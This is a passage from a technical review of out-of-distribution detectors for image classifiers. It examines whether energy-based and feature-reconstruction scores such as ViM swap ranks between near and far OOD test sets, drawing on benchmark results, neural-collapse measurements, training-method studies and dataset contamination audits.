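The joint rise depends largely on four weak methods. Across the nineteen post-hoc methods with ImageNet-1K results, near and far AUROC have a correlation of 0.90. The four score below 65% on near images and also do badly on far ones. Among the other fifteen, the correlation is about −0.1. Removing the worst methods narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation, but here the positive correlation disappears.

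Leaving out ASH and ReAct as well gives a correlation of about −0.8 among the remaining thirteen methods. The cut-offs were chosen after seeing the results, so this number is useful only as a description. It does describe the table well, because poor methods do badly on both near and far images, two methods do well on both, and among the rest a better near score usually comes with a worse far one. For instance, temperature-scaled softmax scores 77.1% on near images and 87.6% on far ones, while ViM scores 72.1% and 92.7%.

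### Do newer papers agree?

Many later papers quote the 2023 figures rather than measuring them again, so their agreement with those figures adds no evidence. Park and colleagues mark their baseline results as taken from the benchmark, and the energy and ViM rows in *OODD* match the benchmark's to two decimal places.

Shin and Kim reran the detectors on ImageNet-1K in 2026, mostly with the benchmark's own code. With the ResNet-50, energy scored 75.9% on near images and 89.5% on far ones, while ViM scored 72.0% and 92.6%, so the ranking still reverses. The nearest-neighbour score was lower than before on near images, at 68.6% instead of 71.1%, but still slightly ahead of energy on far ones. Because Shin and Kim used the same public network as in 2023, their results confirm the calculation but don't show how much the scores would change with a newly trained ResNet-50.

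The leading scores have changed slightly since 2023. The next table lists the best AUROC from these four papers for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 on the other datasets, both with ordinary training. It leaves out methods that adapt to the test images.

| ID data | Best near | Best far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour and FOLD, 90.6 | ViM, 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TULiP, 81.3 | FOLD with ReAct, 83.1 |
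| ImageNet-200 | FOLD, 84.0 | FOLD with ASH, 94.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH with PLUS, 81.3 | ASH, 95.7 |

Park and colleagues built the FOLD detector from the curvature formula, after partly evening out the lengths of the feature vectors. TULiP estimates uncertainty by perturbing the network's weights. PLUS, from Shin and Kim, adds a measure of how unusual an image is along the feature directions most active for its predicted class.

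In every row, different detectors lead on near and far images, but sometimes by only a small margin. On CIFAR-10, FOLD ties for the lead on near images and is 0.1 points behind ViM on far images. On ImageNet-1K, adding PLUS to ASH raises its near AUROC by 3.2 points and lowers its far AUROC by 0.1. The trade-off between near and far performance is much smaller for these detectors than the choice between energy and ViM would suggest.

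OODD, introduced in the paper of that name, gets higher figures on the first three datasets by learning during the test. It stores the features of the images that look least like the training data and treats later images that resemble them as more suspicious. On CIFAR-100 this raises the nearest-neighbour far score from 82.4% to 93.6%, but the near score only from 80.2% to 82.1%. Far images are easier to collect without mistakenly including ID images. The method needs a stream of test images containing enough OOD examples, so its results can't be compared directly with those of a detector that judges each image alone. On ImageNet-1K its near AUROC is 72.7%, still below plain energy.

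The highest pair of results in these papers for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K dates back to 2023, when Zhang and colleagues combined ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on randomly distorted images. They got 82.2% on near sets and 96.1% on far ones.

ASH's lead may depend on the benchmark, however. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on a new, harder OOD set drawn from ImageNet's own validation images. Scores that reshape features or weights, including ASH and ReAct, were the weakest group. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. Most of those networks were newer than ResNet-50, which could explain some of the change. Even the best combination of network and detector had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

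## Does the pattern hold for other networks and training methods?

On ImageNet, the reversal between energy and ViM disappears when a transformer replaces the ResNet-50. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's features using the features of the other patches. Swin, a related design, does this mostly within small windows. Shin and Kim tested the same detectors on both, using the OpenOOD near and far sets. Each cell gives the near AUROC followed by the far AUROC.

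| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 76.02 / 85.23 | 73.52 / 86.04 | 76.75 / 86.30 |
| Largest logit | 76.46 / 89.58 | 68.30 / 83.54 | 75.66 / 84.80 |
| Energy | 75.89 / 89.47 | 62.41 / 78.98 | 73.23 / 81.32 |
| ViM | 72.04 / 92.61 | 77.03 / 92.93 | 75.31 / 93.26 |
| Nearest neighbour | 68.56 / 90.30 | 73.93 / 90.71 | 71.40 / 89.24 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 / 74.10 | 79.03 / 92.65 | 75.20 / 91.51 |
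| ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 53.21 / 51.56 | 46.47 / 44.64 |

ViM beats energy on both near and far images for both transformers. On Swin, its lead still grows with distance, from 2 points on near images to 12 on far ones. On the ViT, its lead is about 14 points on both, so AUROC doesn't show even this weaker form of the pattern.

Most of the change comes from energy, which drops 13 points on near images and 10 on far ones from the ResNet-50 to the ViT. Its FPR95 on the ViT's far sets is 85%, when guessing would give 95%. Comparison with the other logit scores suggests that energy does worse because it counts uncertainty between classes as evidence that an image is familiar, as with the photograph of a cat beside a dog. This hardly matters on the ResNet-50, where energy and the largest logit are within a point of each other. On the ViT's near images, energy is 6 points worse than the largest logit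 and 11 points worse than softmax probability, which counts uncertainty as evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

Other pairs of scores still swap ranks on Swin. Softmax beats ViM by 1.4 points on near images but loses to it by 7 on far ones, and energy and the nearest-neighbour score swap in a similar way. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score both beat softmax and energy on the ViT, for near and far images alike.

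ASH, the best post-hoc detector on the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, performs close to chance on the ViT and worse than chance on Swin. It assumes that small feature values carry little information. That is reasonable for a ResNet, whose features are never negative because they come out of a ReLU, but a transformer's features can be positive or negative.

Mahalanobis distance instead improves, from one of the worst scores on the ResNet-50 to one of the best on the ViT. Its poor performance on the ResNet-50 seems to come largely from differences in the length of the feature vectors. When Shin and Kim first scaled every vector to the same length, its performance rose to 74.7% on near images and 95.1% on far ones. With this scaling, it trails energy by about 1 point on near images and leads by almost 6 on far ones, so it shows the reversal that was missing for this score in OpenOOD.

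The better score can differ between two networks of the same type if their training differs, so the pattern is not simply that transformers favour residuals and convolutional networks favour logits. In the original *ViM* experiments, for example, energy, which is computed from the logits, beat the residual on a ViT with broader pretraining.

### Twenty-two scores on two kinds of network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a plain convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which merges the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broader ones. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by distance from the training set in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

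The experiments used 280 trained copies of VGG-13 and 40 of the ViT. The VGG-13 copies covered three training methods. The first was ordinary classification training, with a separate confidence estimator added afterwards. The second let the network receive hints about the correct label in exchange for a penalty, and the third gave it an extra option to abstain.

One of their two metrics, AUGRC, is calculated by accepting the test images one at a time, starting with the most familiar-looking. After each step, the accepted failures are recorded as a share of all test images. The AUGRC is the average of these shares, so lower is better. In the OOD tests, a failure is an OOD image, and the ID group contains only correctly classified images. For a single OOD set, the AUGRC therefore ranks scores in the same order as the AUROC would on the same images.

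To find the leaders, they ranked the 22 scores separately on each OOD set and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. If so, they compared the scores in pairs. The leaders are the winner and any scores that don't differ significantly from it or from each other. They didn't correct the pairwise tests for the large number of comparisons. With a correction, every group of leaders keeps its members but may gain others, so a score missing from the next table could still be as good as those in it.

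| Distance | Frequent leaders on VGG-13 | Frequent leaders on the fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | PCA reconstruction, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, largest logit, length-normalised Mahalanobis |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM is the largest cosine between an image's features and the weights of any class. Like a logit, it depends on how closely the two vectors match in direction, but it ignores their lengths. fDBD is the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by the features' distance from the average features of the training images. NNGuide multiplies the energy-based confidence by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images.

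On VGG-13, the best scores shift from logit-based to geometric as images get farther from the training data, and this shift is broadly the same for all three training methods. As in OpenOOD, energy ranks lower on far images, but the scores that overtake it are mostly different. Two of them, CTM and fDBD, don't measure reconstruction error. The residual and Mahalanobis distance are among the best scores on far images mainly when the network has the option to abstain. The VGG-13 results therefore support the claim that energy suits near images more strongly than they support the claim that reconstruction error suits far ones.

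CIFAR-10 is again an exception. On this dataset, Energy is among the leading scores at every distance and is the only leader in the middle group. On CIFAR-100, CTM, fDBD and NNGuide lead in the middle group, and only fDBD leads in the far group.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that energy does worse on far images because some of them have feature vectors long enough to make up for a poor match. CTM and fDBD are much less affected because they correct for length. However, the argument is inferred from the change in which scores perform best, and energy could do worse on far images for other reasons. Vaze and colleagues found that unfamiliar objects usually have *shorter* feature vectors, so the long ones would have to come from a minority of images or from particular image sets.

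On the ViT, some form of reconstruction or residual score is among the best at every distance. The PCA version divides the reconstruction error by the length of the feature vector, so shrinking all of an image's features together no longer makes it look more familiar. Kernel PCA applies the same idea after a nonlinear transformation of the features, and it leads in the middle group for three of the four training sets. pNML is also related, because it estimates how easily refitting the last layer could make each possible label fit the image, and this depends partly on how far the features lie outside the directions common in training.

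The ViT's pretraining also covered the classes of Tiny ImageNet, a near set for the CIFAR networks. The two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which of these made reconstruction useful.

### Neural collapse

To explain the different leaders, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how the features of each class are arranged. In a classifier trained for long enough, they tend towards a very regular arrangement called neural collapse:

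1. The features of each class gather around a single point, the class average.
2. The class averages become equally far from the overall average and spread out as widely as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of them for K classes.
3. The weights of each class point in the same direction as its average.

With three classes, the averages form three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, each pair is about 96 degrees apart.

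The third property is the easiest to measure. Put all the class weights in one matrix W and all the class averages, minus the overall average, in another matrix M. The misalignment is

2 − 2 cos(W, M)

where cos(W, M) is the cosine between the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. It is 0 if the weights and averages point in exactly the same directions and 2 if they are unrelated. The scatter in the next table compares the variation within classes with the variation between them, and lower values mean tighter classes.

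| Training set | Misalignment, VGG-13 | Misalignment, ViT | Scatter, VGG-13 | Scatter, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.002 | 0.037 |

VGG-13 is close to collapse and the ViT is far from it, which affects scores that compare features with class weights. If collapse is complete, every ID image of a class has the same features as the class average, so its cosine with that class's weights is 1. In the three-class example, an image halfway between two classes has a cosine of only 0.5 with each, so CTM can easily separate it from ID images. When the weights and averages point in different directions, as they do in the ViT, even a typical ID image has a lower cosine.

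They give a similar explanation for which score does best on each training set with VGG-13. On CIFAR-10, the class averages have nearly equal lengths, so typical images have about the same energy whatever their class, and one energy threshold works for every class. On CIFAR-100, the class weights and averages are less well aligned, so the distance to a class boundary, which fDBD measures, is more informative than the match with a class's weights. On Tiny ImageNet, the classes are most tightly clustered, and CTM does best.

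The last explanation depends on how the scatter is scaled. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divide the usual measure by the number of classes, which is 200 for Tiny ImageNet. Without this division, Tiny ImageNet's scatter for VGG-13 is 0.42, compared with 0.08 for CIFAR-10, so its classes are no longer the tightest. They present these explanations of single datasets as exploratory.

Residuals work better on the less collapsed network, even though complete collapse confines ID features to fewer dimensions than there are classes, which should make anything outside those dimensions stand out. One possible reason is that a network trained from scratch on ten classes learns only the features it needs for those classes, so an unfamiliar image may activate little else.

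A pretrained ViT may keep features that its fine-tuning classes don't require. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give the example of a network pretrained on dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes, then fine-tuned on data that include only the dogs. The dog class probably expands to cover the other three. A wolf then gets a large dog logit and a low energy, but some of the features that distinguished wolves from dogs may remain, and a reconstruction score can respond to them. This would explain why reconstruction helps even on near images. The explanation is plausible but untested, and pretraining may not be the whole reason, since they also cite a finding that transformers collapse less than convolutional networks when both are trained from scratch.

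The evidence for a statistical link between geometry and ranking is stronger. Across all pairs of trained models, differences in eight measures of collapse correlated with differences in how the scores ranked. The correlation was 0.62 and 0.63 for two of the VGG-13 training methods, 0.37 for the one with the option to abstain, and 0.70 for the ViT. The scores thus tend to rank similarly on models with similar geometry. All four correlations remained significant after controlling for classification performance, and three did after also controlling for the training set.

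### Choosing a score from the geometry

If geometry determines which scores work, it should be possible to choose a score without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple predictor on the VGG-13 models. It uses the eight measures of collapse to estimate whether each of the 22 scores will be among the best. When they applied it to 56 ResNet-18 models, it produced shortlists of about eight scores.

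They judged a shortlist by its regret, which is the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 scores. The next table gives the average regret (lower is better).

| Choice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM, the best single score | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

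The predicted shortlist has 55% to 80% lower regret than the best single score, CTM. Part of this reduction comes from having eight chances instead of one, since a random shortlist also beats CTM at every distance. Compared with a random shortlist, the predicted one reduces regret by about 36% on near and middle sets and 65% on far ones, so the measures of collapse do contain useful information. Regret here is calculated using the best of the eight scores on the shortlist, but a user would still have to choose one of them.

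The predictor also gives each model a single shortlist for all distances, so it doesn't match different scores to near and far images. It doesn't transfer well beyond similar convolutional networks. On fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist did about as well as the predictor's. On networks pretrained without labels, with only a classification layer added, the predictor failed on far images.

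In a separate experiment, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected the features onto their main directions of variation before computing each score. On VGG-13, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to make it one of the best scores. The improvement fits Ren and colleagues' argument that the low-variation directions mostly add noise. On the ViT, using the main directions of all the data gave the logit scores a small gain, while PCA reconstruction gained more from using only those of the predicted class.

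### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

Architecture and training usually change together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) varied the training method but kept the architecture and dataset fixed. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet. Some models learned from distorted or blended images, others learned from images altered to fool them, and others first learned to group similar images without labels.

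The eight OOD test sets formed four groups. The near and far groups came from OpenOOD v1.5. An "extreme" group contained handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and a synthetic group imitated problems such as sensor failures.

A more accurate classifier wasn't necessarily a better detector. A model trained with the AugMix distortions had 77.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 89.7%, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. A model trained with the newer TorchVision 2 recipe had 80.9% accuracy but an average AUROC of only 74.3%. Across the 56 models, detection tended to improve as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the standard model's level, and then to decline slightly. The same pattern appeared in all four groups.

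Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC into parts, each attributed to a single factor or a combination of factors. The part for a combination measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the others.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD group | 34.2% |
| Training and detector together | 21.1% |
| Training | 9.7% |
| Training, detector and OOD group together | 8.7% |
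| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector and OOD group together | 5.3% |
| Training and OOD group together | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

If the near–far reversal held for every training method, it would appear in the row for detector and OOD group, but that row accounts for only 5.3%. The combination of training and detector accounts for four times as much. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the extreme sets, the share for detector and OOD group fell to 2.6%. Much of the original share therefore came from digits and clothing rather than from the usual near and far sets.

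Two particular scores could still swap order between near and far images, because these shares average over 21 detectors, many of which may respond to distance in similar ways. A large share also doesn't necessarily mean that the order changes, since the gap between two detectors can widen without reversing. A reversal that appears under only some training methods would contribute to the 8.7% row. For someone choosing a detector, though, how the network was trained seems to matter more than whether the unfamiliar images will be near or far.

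AUROC was generally lowest on near sets, but it often varied most between training methods on the extreme and synthetic sets, which ought to be easy. A detector that was stable on near images could be unreliable on digits. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layer may lose the simple visual information that would identify such images. GRAM, which checks correlations between features at many depths of the network, was notably robust on them.

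Two common ways of blending training images, MixUp and CutMix, can make a detector worse. MixUp averages two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with other techniques that discourage the network from being completely confident. The next table gives the FPR95 on iNaturalist, one of the far sets.

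| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The architecture, training photographs and OOD images are the same in every row. The newer training methods made the feature vectors shorter and less varied, and the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlapped more. ReAct was affected most because it relies on the pattern of large feature values that standard training produces. Scores based on distances between features, such as the nearest-neighbour score and relative Mahalanobis distance, were less affected. A far set can therefore become difficult for logit-based scores when only the training method changes.

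Averaged over the four groups, SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best mean rank across the 56 models, at 5.2 out of 21. GRAM was close behind at 6.5, but SCALE's results varied much more from model to model than GRAM's. ASH, SCALE and ReAct were all at or near their best on the standard model, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern with four ViTs, where distance-based scores and GRAM did fairly well and methods that reshape features did much worse.

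Their results also show that the ranking of scores can depend on whether the ID group includes misclassified images. With only correctly classified images, softmax probability had an average AUROC of 90.7%, slightly higher than the nearest-neighbour score's 89.1%. With only misclassified images, softmax fell to 67.7% and the nearest-neighbour score to 84.0%. With all ID images included, the nearest-neighbour score was higher. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left misclassified images out of their OOD tests, whereas OpenOOD includes them. Leaving them out probably favours logit-based scores in their comparison and may help explain why energy does so well on VGG-13.

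### Reconstruction as a training task

Reconstruction can also be used earlier, to pretrain the network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called MOOD in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*. They pretrained a transformer to predict hidden patches of images, then fine-tuned it as a classifier. On near-OOD tests, MOOD improved on the best earlier result by 2.1 points.

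MOOD reconstructs images only during training. It scores a test image by Mahalanobis distance, so its results don't contradict the usual pattern, in which reconstruction scores work less well on near images. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that filling in missing patches forces the network to learn more about an image than classification requires, because a classifier can often rely on a few distinctive details. The richer features may preserve differences between a known class and a similar unknown one, which a distance can then detect.

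Good pretraining could even make a reconstruction score less effective, because a network that has learned to fill in missing patches in a broad collection of photographs should reconstruct a leopard well too. Its features could still place the leopard far from every known class.

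## Is distance the right explanation, or do the benchmarks create the pattern?

The benchmarks create part of the pattern. Energy and ViM can switch rank between two image sets that both count as far, and on ImageNet the labels "near" and "far" depend on how well existing detectors did. But the CIFAR labels depend only on what the images show, and the two scores switch rank on CIFAR-100 too, so labels based on detector performance can't be the whole explanation.

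### Three ways to call a set near or far

Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR sets by content, but the far sets also come from different sources than the ID data, while every near group includes a set from the same source. If a score does better on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, the difference in either content or source could be the reason.

The out-of-distribution sets for ImageNet were labelled near or far by difficulty, so using those labels to compare detectors is circular. Suppose, for example, that two scores, A and B, have AUROCs unrelated to distance.

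| OOD set | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |

Both scores average 85% across the four sets. If we label the two sets on which B does worst (sets 1 and 2) as near and the other two as far, A leads on near sets by 85% to 80%, and B leads on far sets by 90% to 85%. If we instead label the two sets on which A does worst as near, B leads on near sets and A leads on far sets.

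Sorting by difficulty can therefore produce a spurious reversal, but only if the labels follow one of the compared scores more closely than the other. This probably didn't happen on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues looked at many detectors, and on the ResNet-50 both scores do much worse on the near group, energy by 14 points and ViM by 21, so either score alone would probably have led to much the same groups. ImageNet still can't show that similar images are harder to detect, because its hard sets are near by definition.

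*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) retracts an earlier claim that rested on this mistake. An earlier version of the work compared detectors fitted only on ID data with a classifier that had also seen labelled OOD examples. The gap between them seemed to widen as the OOD data got closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79, but the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. When Balachandran measured closeness with a separate network, the correlation shrank to −0.04.

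Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring distance with CLIP, which is separate from the classifiers they test. They compute four distances between the ID data and each OOD set. Two compare the overall distributions of CLIP's image embeddings and ignore the classes. A third measures the angle between OOD images and the nearest class average, and the fourth compares the images with written descriptions of the known classes. They then use a clustering algorithm to group the OOD sets by these distances. Three groups fitted the distances best for the four smaller training sets, and two fitted best for ImageNet.

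Some datasets change groups under this method. SVHN is far from both CIFAR datasets in OpenOOD, but this method puts it in the middle group for them and in the far group only when Tiny ImageNet is the ID dataset. The ordering doesn't depend much on the version of CLIP. Three versions agreed closely on three of the distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83, though the text-based distance was unstable.

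CLIP distances have weaknesses too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that CLIP may represent fine distinctions poorly, such as those between flower species, and that its distances may not match the mistakes of the classifier being tested. CLIP distances also reflect both content and style, so a pencil drawing of a cat and a photograph of a lamp might be equally far from photographs of cats, the drawing because of its style and the lamp because of its content.

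### What a two-way split can hide

Adding the middle group changes which scores do best. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that eight scores were statistically tied for the lead on far images when they used OpenOOD's two groups. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction led on the middle sets, and the residual score and ViM led on the far ones.

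The large tie makes sense because the test compares average ranks. Suppose a far group contains two middle sets and two more distant ones. One score ranks first on both middle sets and ninth on both distant sets, another does the reverse, and a third ranks fifth on all four. All three have an average rank of 5, even though the third is never the best choice.

Merging the groups therefore tends to hide differences between them in which score performs better. It can also determine which score has the better average in the merged group, because that average depends on how many datasets of each kind the benchmark includes. Splitting the datasets further doesn't solve the problem, because with four or more groups, at least one always contained a single dataset, and its result could reflect any peculiarity of that dataset.

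### Distance has at least two axes

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes. It defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images but not in the probability of each label given an image, and semantic shift as a change in those probabilities but not in the distribution of images. The definition of semantic shift is too strict for real photographs, since adding leopards to a collection of cats also changes the images. In practice, we can only try to keep everything except the class the same.

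The two axes give four kinds of test image:

| | Same style and source | Different style or source |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | Ordinary ID test images | Blurred photographs or drawings of known objects |
| Unknown classes | CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier | SVHN or Textures for a CIFAR-10 classifier |

Near-versus-far comparisons usually compare the two cells in the bottom row. The style changes between them, and the meaning usually moves further away too. If a residual does better on the far sets, either change could be the reason.

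Open-set recognition benchmarks come closer to isolating semantic shift, because they usually split the classes of a single dataset into training classes and held-out classes. Wang and colleagues tested the same scores on these benchmarks and on six standard OOD sets, including SVHN and Textures. They used ResNet-18 and averaged the results of five runs.

The largest logit beat softmax probability on both kinds of benchmark, by 94.4% to 93.4% on the OOD sets and by 90.3% to 88.9% on the open-set tasks. ODIN, a variant of softmax that slightly alters the input image, was worse than both, with 90.9% on the OOD sets and 83.1% on the open-set tasks. Wang and colleagues found that, across all the methods, those that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do well on the other. The largest logit and energy were the most reliable overall.

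This agreement is weak evidence against the reversal, because most of the scores they compared use the logits or softmax probabilities, and scores that respond to similar changes should rank similarly on both kinds of benchmark. They didn't include ViM or a nearest-neighbour distance. The agreement makes energy a reasonable choice on either axis, but leaves open whether a reconstruction score would outperform it when the style changes.

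### When restyled images of known classes must pass

A standard benchmark has no images from the top-right cell of the table, so it doesn't penalise a detector for flagging a drawing of a known object as OOD. Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID group and call this full-spectrum detection. For ImageNet, they used photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, drawings and other renditions of known objects, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. They kept the same OOD images.

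The near AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. The next table shows the near AUROC and then the far AUROC for a ResNet-50. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its class probabilities equal. SHE compares an image's features with stored features from each class.

| Score | Standard ID images | With restyled ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 76.0 / 85.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 |
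| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 / 90.9 | 61.2 / 83.0 |

In the standard test, softmax beats the other two scores on near images and loses to them on far ones. When the test also counts restyled images as ID, softmax loses to both scores on both groups. The near gap between softmax and SHE is only 0.4 points, which is best treated as a tie. Even so, changing only the ID images removed the reversal between near and far images.

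Softmax is slightly more likely to flag a restyled or newly collected ID image than a photograph of an unknown class. Such images make up roughly half of the mixed ID group, and the group's AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their sizes. For the near AUROC to drop from 76% to 61% when these images are added, their own AUROC must be about 46%, below the 50% expected from chance.

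The network misclassifies many of the restyled images, and its accuracy on the ID group fell from 76% to 54%. A low softmax probability may therefore correctly indicate a mistake even when the object belongs to a known class.

Balachandran's experiments also treat STL-10, another collection of photographs, as a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, although the two share nine of their ten classes. The better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance separated them with an AUROC of 77% on one network and 80% on another. Most of these detections would be false alarms under OpenOOD's definitions, caused by a change of source.

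### Far sets that disagree with each other

If distance explained the ranking, the same score should work best on all sets with the same near or far label. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, report results that clearly contradict this. They trained a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on images of plants and patterns, and on two scene collections, Places and SUN. The figures are AUROC percentages.

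| Score | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 94.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 80.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 95.6 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 75.2 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 91.4 |
| ViM | 87.2 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 96.6 |

ViM beats energy by 16 points on Textures but loses by 8 to 10 points on the other three sets. OpenOOD classifies both iNaturalist and Textures as far from ImageNet, so the ranking of the two scores reverses within the far group. This reversal is also much larger than the near–far reversal between the same two scores on any of OpenOOD's main benchmarks.

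Which score performs better depends on the datasets included. On iNaturalist and Textures alone, ViM averages 91.9% and energy 87.7%. With Places and SUN added, energy averages 89.5% and ViM 86.6%. Changing which datasets count as far could therefore create or remove a reversal, even if the labels and measurements are correct.

The nearest-neighbour score doesn't fit a simple division between energy and feature distances. It beats energy by almost 10 points on Textures, but it is also slightly better on iNaturalist and at most about two points worse on the scenes. Whatever makes Textures unusual helps all three feature-based scores, but only Mahalanobis distance and ViM do much worse than energy elsewhere.

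Textures may be unusual because many of its images show a repeated pattern that fills the frame. Photographs of plants or landscapes are composed more like ordinary ImageNet photographs, even if their subjects are unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues describe Textures as easy to separate in feature space, but their experiment doesn't show whether this is because the images lack objects, repeat a pattern or have some other property.

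### Known objects hidden in OOD images

Some OOD test images show objects the classifier was trained to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1K object, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD set | OpenOOD group for ImageNet | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 41.6% |
| Textures | Far | 25.6% |
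| OpenImage-O | Far | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 2.5% |

NINCO, the other near set, should contain almost no known objects, because images showing them were removed by hand. Some known objects get into test sets because class names overlap, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. Others get in by accident, as when a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate, or an image labelled "striped" in Textures shows a zebra.

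In the simplest case, a share c of the supposed OOD images score just like ordinary ID images. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × clean AUROC + c × 50%

If c is 41.6%, a score with an AUROC of 80% on clean images appears to reach only 67.5%. Contamination multiplies the difference between two scores' AUROCs by 1 − c, which shrinks it but keeps its sign. On SSB-hard, energy's lead of 6.5 points over ViM on the ResNet-50 would be about 11 points on clean images. ViM's lead of 9.3 points on Textures would rise to 12.5. Under this assumption, contamination makes the reversal look smaller than it is.

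The assumption may fail because detectors respond differently to the hidden objects. In one photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, which are a known class. A vision transformer recognises the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counts this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 misclassifies the image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is so low that its detector flags the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

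Two scores on the same network could differ in the same way. A close-up of a zebra's stripes might have both a large zebra logit and an unusually long residual. Because the benchmark labels the image out-of-distribution, the large logit would lower energy's AUROC, while the long residual might raise ViM's. Contamination could explain some of ViM's lead on Textures, but to explain all of it, ViM's AUROC on the contaminated images would have to be 36 points higher than energy's (9.3 divided by 0.256), which would be an extreme difference.

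Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared two detectors on a vision transformer before and after removing the contaminated images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. On Places, where 59.5% of the sampled images contained known objects, this share fell by 19.6% for softmax and 26.3% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance also improved more on each of the other three sets. Contamination can therefore change the apparent gap between two detectors as well as their individual results.

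### Classes the model has already learned

A more serious error is to label a whole training class as OOD. Balachandran found this in a near-OOD test on scanned documents, where the model had trained on memos, the supposedly unknown class. A detector that used the network's reaction to small disturbances had an AUROC of 33%, which rose to 91% after Balachandran retrained the model without memos.

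The leak also changed the order of two standard scores. The nearest-neighbour score reached 63% and Mahalanobis distance 56% with memos in the training data, compared with 92% and 94% after the memos were removed. A leak like this could therefore create a near–far reversal, especially since leaks are most likely when someone chooses an out-of-distribution class that resembles the known ones.

A classifier given labelled examples can separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the network has already learned to tell it apart, but detectors fitted only on ID data do not flag it as unusual. In a controlled test, checking for this combination identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings.

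Balachandran then checked 24 pairings of standard image sets with CIFAR-trained networks. The test flagged only one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. No training class had leaked in that pairing, but it is hard because many of CIFAR-10's broad classes overlap in content with finer classes in CIFAR-100. Such leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the reversal on CIFAR-100. The audit didn't cover ImageNet's near sets, where the known objects in SSB-hard are a related problem.

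### Detectors that learn which dataset they face

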